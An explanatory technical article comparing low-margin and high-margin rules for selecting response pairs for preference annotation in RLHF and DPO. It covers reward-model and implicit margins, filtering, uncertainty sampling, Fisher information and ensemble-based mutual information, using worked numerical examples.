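# Low-margin versus high-margin response pairs as targets for preference annotation

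## Preference pairs, reward models and the labelling budget

In preference annotation, a step in training language models, a person or another AI model acting as judge reads two responses to the same prompt, called a preference pair, and records which one is better. Developers collect thousands of these labels and use them to steer a model toward the kind of answer people prefer. Comparison is popular partly for practical reasons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgments of quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations of a good answer.

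A language model can produce any number of responses to a prompt at little cost, but each label takes time and money. Developers therefore need an acquisition rule, a rule for choosing which unlabelled pairs of responses to send to annotators. The rule can pick low-margin pairs, whose two responses get almost the same score from the current model, or high-margin pairs, whose scores are far apart. Either way, the scores come from the same training pipeline that later uses the labels.

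### How developers collect comparisons

The best-known use of preference labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: training a language model that can follow instructions, collecting preference data and fitting a reward model to it, and optimizing the language model against that reward model. The language model being trained is called the policy. Developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, to measure how far the policy has moved from it.

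Early projects showed how noisy preference labels are. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers bought labels from the data company Scale AI and sent it written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. When the researchers themselves compared four samples at a time, they agreed with one another only about 60 per cent of the time. OpenAI later hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that these labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, on a set of 33,000 training prompts, and agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time.

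Human labels are still expensive. According to Lambert, a typical contract delivers data in weekly batches over about six weeks, and a smaller contract costs around $500,000. Teams expect to discard a good part of the early batches because they spend the first weeks calibrating the instructions. AI judges are far cheaper and now do much of the labelling. Academic studies find that their labels perform comparably to human ones, though Lambert adds that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Research papers often use the word "oracle" for whatever supplies the labels in an experiment, whether a group of people, a language model acting as judge or a fixed reward model.

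### From labels to scores

Annotators disagree, so a useful account of their labels has to deal in probabilities. Nearly all the work on preference pairs relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), a single number that nobody observes, and that the chance of preferring response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

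where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. It equals one half when z is zero and climbs toward 1 as z grows. The unobserved difference in reward is the true margin of the pair.

The discussion from here on uses one small example. Suppose a reward model scores four responses to one prompt, giving A 3.0, B 2.8, C 1.0 and D −1.0. The four responses make six pairs, and the formula converts the score difference in each pair into a predicted preference.

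| Pair | Difference in score | Predicted chance that the higher-scoring response wins |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.2 | 55% |
| B and C | 1.8 | 86% |
| A and C | 2.0 | 88% |
| C and D | 2.0 | 88% |
| B and D | 3.8 | 98% |
| A and D | 4.0 | 98% |

The percentages in the table depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to all four scores would leave every percentage unchanged, so D's negative score does not mean that D is bad in any absolute sense. Doubling all four scores would double the differences, which would raise the prediction for A over B from 55 to 60 per cent.

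A reward model is an attempt to estimate these hidden rewards from labels. Developers usually take a language model and add a small linear layer that reads the model's internal state at the end of the response and returns one number. They then adjust the parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible, a procedure statisticians call maximum likelihood. For a single pair this amounts to minimizing

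loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

where "chosen" is the response the annotator preferred. If the model already scores the chosen response 2.0 higher, the loss is 0.13. With equal scores it is 0.69, and if the model has the order wrong by 2.0 it is 2.13.

The label in this formula records which response the annotator preferred, but not by how much. An annotator who finds A much better than D gives the same kind of label as one who finds A slightly better than B. Many annotation interfaces also collect the strength of the preference, but Lambert reports that the most common practice is to discard it. Meta used preference strength in the loss for its Llama 2 model, then dropped the term in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. Without this information, a reward model can learn that one response is much better than another only from the pattern across many comparisons.

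The resulting scores are fairly rough estimates. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models correctly predicted 72 per cent of preferences from the labelers who had supplied their training data and 70 per cent from other labelers. The labelers agreed with one another at about the same rate, so there may not have been much room to do better. With this level of accuracy, the 3.0 and 2.8 in the example could easily be in the wrong order.

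### Training without a separate reward model

Classical RLHF fits a reward model and then runs reinforcement learning against it, which requires training several models and sampling from the policy throughout. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. Much of the research on choosing pairs uses DPO, which also produces its own score for every response.

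It starts from the usual RLHF objective. The policy π should earn a high expected reward but pay a penalty for drifting away from the reference model π₀. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. A larger β keeps the policy closer to where it began. This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

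The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to 1. In the four-response example with β = 1, the best policy would raise the odds of A over D by a factor of about 55 and those of A over B by a factor of only 1.2.

Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

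r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Two responses to the same prompt share it, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a way to write the probability of a preference using nothing but the policy and the reference model. Put the policy under training in place of the ideal one, and the loss for one pair becomes

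DPO loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen | x) / π₀(chosen | x)) − β log(π(rejected | x) / π₀(rejected | x))).

This is the reward-model loss with the score replaced by the implied reward, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference model's. The implied reward is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. If β = 0.1 and the policy now gives the chosen response twice its original probability and the rejected response half, the implied rewards are +0.07 and −0.07, and the predicted preference for the chosen response is 53 per cent. When the policy is still identical to the reference model, every implied reward is zero and the predicted preference is 50 per cent for every pair.

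### More pairs than labels

In the basic DPO recipe, the developer samples two responses for each prompt and has that pair labelled. With three or more responses per prompt, the developer can choose which pairs to label. N responses make N(N−1)/2 possible pairs, which is 6 for four responses and 28 for eight.

In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) sampled eight responses to each of 20,000 instructions, which gives 560,000 possible pairs, and sent one pair per instruction to the oracle for labelling. This requires no more labelling than sampling only two responses would, but the pair comes from a more varied set. They contrast this with the usual practice in repeated rounds of preference training, where annotators would have to read and rank all eight responses to produce one training pair, made up of the best and the worst.

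Ranking every response and using all 28 comparisons takes more reading time, and comparisons from one prompt overlap heavily. If A beats B and B beats C, comparing A with C adds little information. Ouyang and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they shuffled all the comparisons from their rankings into one dataset. A single pass over it made the reward model overfit, that is, fit its training examples at the expense of new ones. They fixed this by processing all comparisons from a prompt together. The extra pairs from a ranking are therefore less useful than the same number of labels spread over new prompts, so a developer with a fixed budget has reason to be selective.

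Developers can also select pairs at two levels, which Yang and colleagues call instance-level and corpus-level. Instance-level selection chooses one pair from the responses to a given prompt, while corpus-level selection compares pairs across all prompts and sends only some for labelling. Either can favour small or large margins, but corpus-level selection also changes which prompts end up in the training data.

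Suppose the budget allows one label for the four responses in the example. The low-margin rule selects A and B, which score 3.0 and 2.8. Labelling this pair is useful because the model gives A only a 55% chance of being preferred, so the annotator's choice adds information the model could not have predicted. The high-margin rule selects A and D, which score 3.0 and −1.0. Labelling this pair is useful because the annotator is unlikely to get it wrong, and the pair gives the policy a clear contrast between an answer to imitate and one to avoid.

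The two rules can disagree about a pair even when they agree on the principle, because researchers measure the margin in different ways. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that some take it from a separate reward model and others from the policy's implied rewards.

To find out which rule works better, researchers train models on the pairs each rule selects and compare those models on benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a GPT-4 Turbo judge prefers a model's responses to those of a GPT-4 Turbo baseline on 805 instructions. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version that estimates what the win rate would be if both sides wrote equally long answers. Without this correction, one model's win rate varied between 23 and 64 per cent depending on whether it was asked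 for concise or detailed answers. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, which also uses a model as judge and compares answers with a strong baseline's on 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models.

RewardBench 2 tests reward models rather than policies. In five of its six domains, it measures how often a reward model gives its highest score to the one correct response out of four, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that a high-scoring reward model can still produce a markedly worse policy if the two come from different base models. An acquisition rule that improves reward models therefore still needs to be tested on the policies trained with them.

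## The different quantities called the margin

Researchers compute the margin from reward-model scores, from the policy's implied rewards, or sometimes from ratings that a judge gives along with the label. The same pair may therefore have a small margin in one paper and a large margin in another, and two experiments that seem to contradict each other may have tested different rules for selecting pairs.

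### Four margins and who can compute them

The true margin is the unobserved difference in reward between two responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it equals the log odds that an annotator prefers the first response to the second. If 98 out of 100 annotators would choose A over D, the true margin is log(98/2), or about 3.9. Nobody knows this number for a new pair, and estimating it would take many labels of that pair. In a simulation, however, it can be available. Yang and colleagues used the reward model PairRM as their oracle, so they could have looked up its output for any pair in advance. An acquisition rule must not use that output, because its purpose is to choose pairs whose labels aren't yet known.

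The explicit margin is |r(x, A) − r(x, B)|, where r is now the score from a separate reward model. Anyone with such a model can compute it for an unlabelled pair. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) calls it the external margin. It is an estimate of the true margin and includes the reward model's errors.

The implicit margin uses the implied rewards from DPO:

implicit margin = β · |log(π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)) − log(π(B | x) / π₀(B | x))|.

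Computing the DPO implicit reward margin requires the probability of each response under both the policy and the reference model, but no preference label. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) cites as an advantage that developers don't need to train a separate reward model. Some papers leave out β, which doesn't affect the ranking of pairs because it scales every margin equally.

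Stated preference strength is how much better the annotator or judge rates the preferred response. It is collected with the label, so an acquisition rule cannot use it to choose pairs. It can also differ from the true margin even when every annotator is careful and honest. Suppose two responses differ only in that one has a spelling mistake. Nearly everyone picks the correctly spelled response, so the true margin is large, but each annotator would rate that response only slightly better. On a politically divisive prompt, half the annotators may strongly favour one response and half the other, so the true margin is zero although the stated strength is high.

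Ratings also have a calibration problem. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* that annotators who agree on which response is better may still give inconsistent scores. They propose asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger, for example their preference for A over D or for A over B. The answers rank preferences by strength without requiring annotators to share a numerical scale.

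| Margin | Who can compute it | Available before labelling? |
|---|---|---|
| True margin | Nobody, except an experimenter who simulates the oracle | No |
| Explicit margin | Anyone with a suitable reward model | Yes |
| Implicit margin | Anyone with response probabilities from the policy and the reference model | Yes, but zero until the policy changes |
| Stated strength | The annotator or judge | No |

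### One pair with a large and a small margin

The next table adds invented lengths and probabilities to the four responses from the earlier example. It assumes a policy that has had some DPO training with β = 0.1. Length is in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The log ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's.

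| Response | Reward-model score | Length in tokens | Log ratio | Implied reward | Log ratio per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 200 | +2 | +0.2 | +0.01 |
| B | 2.8 | 200 | −6 | −0.6 | −0.03 |
| C | 1.0 | 40 | −2 | −0.2 | −0.05 |
| D | −1.0 | 50 | +1 | +0.1 | +0.02 |

A and D have the largest explicit margin of the six pairs, 4.0, which gives a predicted preference of 98 per cent for A. They also have the smallest implicit margin. Training has made both responses somewhat more likely, so their implied rewards differ by only 0.1, and the policy's predicted preference for A is about 52 per cent. A and B have the smallest explicit margin, 0.2, and the largest implicit margin, 0.8.

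A developer who labels low-margin pairs would therefore choose A and B if the reward model measures the margin, and A and D if the policy does. The reason to label A and D also differs from the usual reason to label a low-margin pair. The reward model's score suggests that annotators will easily agree that A is better, but the policy has not yet learned the distinction.

### Implicit margins before training

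At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero. Every pair therefore has an implicit margin of zero, and a rule that ranks pairs by this margin makes an arbitrary first selection.

Researchers get around this in different ways. Yang and colleagues first trained their policy with DPO on 10,000 existing preference pairs, so the margins were no longer zero when selection began. Deng and colleagues trained a small model on 2,000 randomly chosen pairs and used its implied rewards to rank the rest. Huang and colleagues replaced the DPO reward with one from SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model:

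SimPO reward = β · log π(y | x) / |y|,

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. This is the average log probability per token, multiplied by β. If the policy gives A a log probability of −240 and D one of −100, the averages are −1.2 and −2.0. The pair has a margin of 0.8β even before training.

The SimPO reward is closely related to the DPO reward. If the reference model gave each of V possible tokens the same probability, 1/V, at every step, DPO's log ratio per token would be log π(y | x) / |y| + log V, and the constant log V would cancel when two responses are compared. But the usual reference model is a trained language model, and replacing it with a uniform one changes what the margin measures. DPO's margin reflects how training has changed the probabilities of two responses, while SimPO's margin before training compares how probable they already are under the starting model.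 A fluent wrong answer can have a high SimPO reward, so a "small implicit margin" in the work of Huang and colleagues is different from a small DPO margin.

### Length normalisation

A response's log probability is a sum over its tokens, so small changes at each token can add up to a large log ratio for a long response. Dividing each log ratio by the length of its response before taking the difference can correct for this.

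The last column of the table applies per-token normalisation to the example, which changes the order of the pairs. C and D, which had the second-smallest implicit margin, now have the largest. Normalisation can also change which response in a pair is preferred. Without it, A has a higher implied reward than D, but D has the higher log ratio per token.

Yang and colleagues found that normalisation considerably changed the ranking of pairs across their whole collection. They then trained policies on pairs selected with and without it and had the oracle compare the results. When they chose the smallest-margin pair for each prompt, the policy trained with normalised margins won 47.8 per cent of comparisons, with a spread of 2.1 points. The other variants they tested came within a point of an even split. They recommend leaving the margins unnormalised, though the evidence for a difference is thin.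 In this experiment, normalisation affected which pairs were selected much more than it affected the quality of the resulting policy.

### Ranking within a prompt or across the collection

Instance-level and corpus-level selection can pick different pairs even when both use the same margin. Suppose a second prompt has four responses, E to H, with reward-model scores of 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, and the budget allows two labels.

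A high-margin rule applied within each prompt selects A and D from the first prompt, with a margin of 4.0, and E and H from the second, with a margin of 0.3. Applied across the collection, the same rule selects A and D and then B and D, whose margin is 3.8, so the second prompt gets no label. The low-margin rule applied across the collection puts both labels on the second prompt, where three pairs have a margin of 0.1, and none on the first.

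The largest margin within a prompt may therefore be small compared with margins across the collection. E and H are a high-margin pair when ranked within their prompt but a low-margin pair when ranked across prompts. Ranking across prompts also requires the reward model's scale to be consistent, so that a difference of 1.0 means about the same for two poems as for two answers to an arithmetic question. Reward model training does not guarantee this consistency.

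Developers can use both operations in sequence, for example by taking the smallest-margin pair for each prompt and then keeping the pairs with the largest margins among those. Yang and colleagues mention this combination but did not test it. When they compared rankings within prompts, they chose randomly across prompts, and when they compared rankings across prompts, they chose randomly within them, which isolates the effect of each operation. If researchers report only that they "selected small margins", readers can't tell which operation they used.

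### How far the margins agree

The choice of formula would hardly matter if all the margins ranked pairs similarly. Deng and colleagues tested whether they do, using UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs with quality scores from language models. They took explicit margins from Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and implicit margins from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that they had trained on 2,000 pairs.

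The correlation between implicit and explicit margins was weak. Pairs with large positive implicit margins had explicit margins across the whole range, including strongly negative ones, where the reward model scored the rejected response higher. Deng and colleagues saw the same pattern on the other datasets they examined. But the implicit margins from Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters correlated strongly with each other, so a developer could use a small model to compute implicit margins for a larger one with less compute. The two models belong to the same family and may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is evidence that the measure is stable rather than that it is accurate.

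A later measurement by Chittepu and colleagues suggests that training on more than 2,000 pairs makes implicit margins more meaningful, but not by much. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the full UltraFeedback training set and compared its implied reward differences on test pairs with the differences in the judges' scores. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, was 0.29. The Spearman correlation, which compares only their rankings, was 0.30. With only 5,000 training pairs, the correlations were 0.12 and 0.14.

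A Pearson correlation of 0.29 means that one quantity accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in the other. The same model ranked 71 per cent of the test pairs correctly, so its implied rewards were a better guide to which response the judges preferred than to how strongly they preferred it. When Chittepu and colleagues included the judges' score differences in the training loss, the correlation rose only to 0.34. They call these score differences the "ground-truth margin", but the differences are between ratings given by language models, so the correlations show how closely implicit margins match the judges' stated strength of preference, not how closely they match the true margin.

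Explicit margins can also conflict with each other, because they depend partly on the reward model that produces them. Deng and colleagues examined pairs of the best and worst responses according to one strong reward model. Many of these pairs were ambiguous according to a second reward model with similar benchmark results.

The implicit margin predicts the oracle's choices, but only weakly. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the policy's ranking matched the oracle's for 55 per cent of pairs when they chose the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt, and for 63 per cent when they chose the pair with the largest.

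### Selecting before and after labelling

Unlike an acquisition rule, a filter removes pairs from an already labeled dataset, so it can compare each label with the model's prediction. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses notation that shows this difference. It puts the two responses in a fixed order that does not depend on the label, for instance by hashing their text. The margin d is the implied reward of the first response minus that of the second. The label Y is +1 if the annotator prefers the first response and −1 otherwise.

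Suppose d = 2, so the model gives the first response an 88 per cent chance of winning. An acquisition rule can use d, including its sign, but not the product Y · d, which is +2 if the annotator agrees with the model and −2 if not. The absolute margin is 2 in both cases.

Filters often depend on that product. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes one that drops every pair whose rejected response scores at least as high as the chosen one. Deng and colleagues also filter by signed margins, subtracting the rejected response's score from the chosen one's. They trained policies on different sets of 2,000 labelled UltraFeedback pairs and used GPT-4 to judge the policies. Pairs with the most positive explicit margins gave a win rate of 91 per cent, and those with the most negative gave 26 per cent. For implicit margins, the figures were 90 and 37 per cent. Random pairs gave 83 per cent.

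Large positive and large negative margins are both large in absolute value. A high-margin acquisition rule cannot exclude the harmful pairs in advance, because they are harmful when the label disagrees with the score, which is known only after labelling. The success of a filter that keeps large positive margins is therefore only indirect evidence for high-margin acquisition. Filtering also does not reduce the cost of labelling, since a developer who trains on the best tenth of UltraFeedback has still paid for labels on the other nine tenths.

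The difference narrows when a reward model supplies the labels. In the datasets that Huang and colleagues use, the chosen response is always the one that the labelling model scores higher. If the same model also provides the explicit margin, the margin's sign shows which response is labelled as chosen. That label can still be wrong. Huang and colleagues describe a pair in which the reward model favoured a wrong answer by 6.2 while the policy favoured the correct one by 5.5. Both absolute margins are large, so the pair looks clear-cut by either measure. A developer can detect the conflict by comparing the two signs before asking any human.

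### Rules named after uncertainty

A rule's name is a poor guide to the margins it selects. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) treats pairs with small reward differences as the most ambiguous and sends these near-ties to annotators, as a reader would expect. Elsewhere, a rule based on uncertainty can select the widest margins available.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a rule it describes as "uncertainty-based". The rule first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, where the policy spreads its probability over many possible responses. From these prompts it selects the pairs with the largest implicit margins. The rule therefore selects prompts where the policy is uncertain what to write, but pairs where the policy's implied rewards clearly favour one response.

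The rule follows *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), in which Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues call the absolute implicit margin "certainty" and prefer large values. They expect high-entropy prompts to produce more incorrect predictions, which would be valuable to correct. *CoAct* (2026) uses the same rule as a baseline but attributes to it the hypothesis that such prompts produce more uncertain predictions. These claims differ about margins, since a confidently wrong prediction has a large implicit margin and an uncertain one has a small margin.

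Uncertainty can also refer to the scores themselves. Suppose a reward model estimates one response at 3 and another at −1, but either estimate could be off by 2. The expected margin is 4, but it could be as large as 8. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) introduces a rule called DeltaUCB that uses such optimistic estimates to find the pair with the largest possible difference in quality. The rule accounts for uncertainty but still favours high-margin pairs.

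## Low-margin pairs and how much a label can teach

The argument for low-margin pairs is that their labels are the hardest to predict, and a less predictable label carries more information. If every label costs the same, a developer should therefore spend the budget on ties, where each response wins half the time.

Entropy puts a number on this. If a response wins with probability p, the entropy of the label in bits is

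H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A label's entropy equals 1 bit when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 as the outcome becomes certain. In the four-response example, the label for A and B has an entropy of 0.99 bits and the label for A and D has 0.13, so the low-margin label looks more than seven times as valuable.

The arithmetic is right, but it measures only the uncertainty in a single label, and a developer wants a reward function that predicts other labels too. A fair coin toss has a full bit of entropy but reveals nothing about what annotators value. The argument for labeling ties therefore depends on whether unpredictable labels are also informative about the reward model's parameters.

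### Uncertainty sampling

The idea of labelling the examples that the current model is least certain about is older than language models. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, called it uncertainty sampling. They trained classifiers to decide whether a news headline belonged to a category such as "bonds" or "hostages". Each classifier started from three headlines in the category and estimated the probability that each of the others belonged to it. Lewis and Gale then looked up the correct labels for four headlines with probabilities near 50 per cent, two above and two below, and retrained the classifier. After 249 rounds they had used about 1,000 labels from a pool of 319,463 headlines. Random sampling needed up to 500 times as many labels to produce an equally effective classifier.

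Such a large saving is unlikely to carry over to preference pairs. The categories were rare, and even the most common one covered only about one headline in 200, so a random sample consisted almost entirely of headlines that clearly fell outside the category. Preference pairs don't have this imbalance, since every pair has a winner. A fixed rule also decided each headline's category, by checking whether the news agency's keyword contained a certain string. A prediction of 50 per cent therefore mostly reflected what the classifier had not yet learned. In preference annotation, it can also mean that annotators would split evenly, even if the model predicts their choices accurately.

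Lewis and Gale warned that a single classifier tends to underestimate its uncertainty. They described an alternative, query by committee, which draws two classifiers at random from all those consistent with the labels so far and requests a label only where the two disagree. Other researchers had proved that this method needs very few labels, but their proofs assumed noise-free labels.

Uncertainty sampling for a reward model means choosing the pairs with the smallest explicit margins. The 2025 survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* calls this rule a heuristic and contrasts it with methods based on Fisher information, which measure how much information a label provides about the model's parameters.

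### The Fisher information of a comparison

Fisher information measures how precisely data determine an unknown parameter. With many labels, the variance of the best estimate is roughly one divided by the Fisher information.

The calculation is simple if the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y), where φ is a list of numbers that describes the response and w is the list of weights to learn. The final layer of a typical reward model has this form, with the model's internal state as φ. For a pair A and B, let z = φ(x, A) − φ(x, B) be the difference in features. The difference in reward is u = w · z, and the annotator prefers A with probability p = σ(u).

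To see what one label contributes, take the logarithm of its probability and differentiate with respect to the weights. The result is (label − p) · z, where the label is 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. Fisher information is the average square of this quantity, and the average square of (label − p) is p(1 − p), so

Fisher information = p(1 − p) · z zᵀ.

The term z zᵀ is a matrix because a label can be informative about some combinations of weights and uninformative about others. Information from separate labels adds up.

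*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) builds its acquisition rule on this formula. The factor p(1 − p) favours low-margin pairs, since it is 0.25 at a tie and only 0.018 when one response has about a 98 per cent chance of winning. But z zᵀ grows with the square of the difference in features, which neither the margin nor the entropy of the label measures.

### Two kinds of tie

Suppose annotators give accuracy a weight of 2 and clarity a weight of 1. In one pair, the responses are nearly identical, but the first is better by 0.05 on accuracy and worse by 0.1 on clarity. The difference in reward is 2 × 0.05 − 0.1, which is zero. In another pair, the first response is better by 1 on accuracy and worse by 2 on clarity, so the difference in reward is again zero.

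Each label is equally likely to go either way, so both have an entropy of 1 bit. But the features in the second pair differ by 20 times as much, so its label carries 400 times the Fisher information. That label helps determine whether one unit of accuracy outweighs two units of clarity. A label for the near-copies provides almost no information, and a label for two identical responses provides none because z is zero. Uncertainty sampling ranks all of these pairs equally.

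Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found the same problem in robotics. Suppose a robot has to learn how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate, and considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. It might ask the owner to compare 4.9 with 5.1, because the answer would rule out half of the possible speeds, but a person can barely tell the two apart. This question comes from a popular rule called volume removal, which selects the question expected to eliminate the most candidate reward functions. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the same option twice achieves the highest score under this rule, though the answer teaches the robot nothing. They argue that the rule works in practice only because the optimization usually stops at some other question first.

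The risk also applies to language models. Two samples from the same policy may be close paraphrases, and picking the pair with the smallest margin out of 28 could easily select such a pair.

Market researchers have more control over their ties. In *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs*, Huber and Zwerina (1996) showed that surveys become statistically more efficient if designers use prior estimates to offer people options of similar appeal. A survey designer can create the informative kind of tie by inventing products with very different attributes and adjusting them until they are about equally attractive. A developer who selects from sampled responses is limited to the combinations that the policy produces.

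Adaptively selecting near-ties can also distort the estimates. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (2004) proves this for a simple survey about products with two yes-or-no features. Choosing questions by metric utility balance, a version of the near-tie rule, inflates the estimated weights, and small weights are inflated proportionally more than large ones.

### The margin that reveals the size of a weight

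Even an informative tie leaves something out. Suppose responses differ in only one respect, such as the number of factual errors, and the developer can choose how large the difference is. Write z = s · d, where d is the fixed direction in which the features differ and s is the size of the difference. The unknown coefficient is c = w · d, the reward per unit of difference, so u = sc. The Fisher information about c is

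s² p(1 − p) = u² p(1 − p) / c².

Since c is the same for every pair, the best pair has the largest u² p(1 − p). This quantity is zero at a tie, peaks at u ≈ 2.4, where the better response wins about 92 per cent of the time, and then falls because p(1 − p) shrinks faster than u² grows. The next table applies the formula to the four responses from the earlier example, assuming that they differ only along one such direction and that their scores are correct.

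| Pair | Difference in reward, u | Entropy of the label, in bits | p(1 − p) | u² p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.248 | 0.01 |
| B and C | 1.8 | 0.59 | 0.122 | 0.39 |
| A and C | 2.0 | 0.53 | 0.105 | 0.42 |
| C and D | 2.0 | 0.53 | 0.105 | 0.42 |
| B and D | 3.8 | 0.15 | 0.021 | 0.31 |
| A and D | 4.0 | 0.13 | 0.018 | 0.28 |

The label for A and B is the least predictable and also the least informative. The label for the high-margin pair, A and D, is about 28 times as informative, and labels for the pairs with a difference of 2.0 are even more informative. Comparing two responses with the same number of errors cannot show how much errors matter, and comparing a flawless response with a hopeless one has the same result whether errors matter a lot or enormously.

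But this calculation concerns the size of one coefficient, and a developer may care more about the proportions between several. The ranking of responses depends only on those proportions, since doubling every weight leaves the order unchanged. Doubling every reward also affects the ideal policy in the same way as halving β, which developers can tune anyway. Ties look much better for learning proportions. The useful part of z is then the part that trades one quality against another without changing the total reward. For a given amount of this trade-off, the label is most informative when p(1 − p) is largest, which happens at a tie. The comparison between accuracy and clarity was an example.

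A low-margin rule therefore suits a developer who wants to know how annotators weigh competing qualities, if the responses differ in those qualities. It is a poor way to find out how strongly annotators feel about any one quality.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

These calculations treat p as known, but a developer has only the model's estimate. A predicted preference of 50 per cent can come from two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data would remove, as when a reward model's training data has too few comparisons to show how much annotators value brevity. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the labels that remains however much data the developer collects, as when annotators split evenly over two equally good poems.

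A single score difference cannot separate the two, but an ensemble of reward models can give an estimate. The developer trains several models on the same labels, for instance from different random starting points, and compares their predictions. Where they disagree, the existing labels have not settled the matter. The mutual information between the new label and the model's parameters is

mutual information = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction).

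The first term is the total uncertainty about the label. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if one knew which ensemble member was right. Bıyık and colleagues interpret the first as the robot's uncertainty about the person's answer and the second as the person's own uncertainty when answering.

| Predicted chance that the first response wins | Average | Total uncertainty, in bits | Remaining uncertainty, in bits | Mutual information, in bits |
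|---|---|---|---|---|
| All members 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Half 60%, half 40% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Half 90%, half 10% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Half 95%, half 55% | 75% | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| All members 98% | 98% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

Three of these pairs are ties according to the average prediction, yet their labels provide 0, 0.03 and 0.53 bits of information. If every member of the ensemble predicts 50 per cent, either label is equally compatible with all of them. If half predict 90 per cent and half predict 10, either label is strong evidence for the half that predicted it. The pair with predictions of 95 and 55 per cent is not a tie, because every member predicts the same winner, but its label provides almost six times as much information as the label for the pair with predictions of 60 and 40.

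A low-margin rule therefore helps most with pairs in which the model scores both responses about equally but annotators prefer one. Such pairs are probably common early in training, when many of the model's estimated ties are mistakes. They become rarer as the model improves, and more of the remaining ties are pairs on which annotators disagree.

In simulations and a user study, Bıyık and colleagues found that robots learned faster from questions chosen by mutual information than from those chosen by volume removal. People also found the mutual-information questions easier to answer, which matters if annotators make more mistakes when the options are close.

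The method took longer to succeed with language models. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) report that an earlier attempt found no benefit over random selection. They attribute this partly to poor uncertainty estimates and partly to labelling in batches. If one pair gets a high score, a nearly identical pair does too, so a rule that scores each pair separately selects both, even though labelling one leaves little to learn from the other.

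Melo and colleagues trained an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model and added a term to the acquisition rule that favours prompts unlike those already selected. Compared with random selection, their method needed about 33 per cent fewer human labels on Reddit summaries and 68 per cent fewer on news summaries. It also beat rules that used the uncertainty scores without the prompt term, so some of the saving came from more varied prompts.

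### The case for moderate differences

Shen and colleagues take both factors of the Fisher information into account by using D-optimal design, a method from classical statistics. It selects the set of pairs for which the total Fisher information matrix has the largest determinant, which shrinks the uncertainty about all the weights together. Adding one pair to the existing data multiplies the determinant by

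1 + p(1 − p) · v,

where v is the variance of the model's current estimate of that pair's reward difference. A pair therefore scores well if its label is hard to predict and its reward difference is poorly known.

A tie between near-copies might have a v of 0.01, which gives a factor of 1.0025. A pair with a difference of 2 and a variance of 1 gives 1.105, and one with a difference of 4 and the same variance gives 1.018. An exact tie with a variance of 1 gives the highest factor of the four, 1.25. Ties get a low factor only if the two responses are so similar, or the model's estimate for them is already so precise, that little remains to learn.

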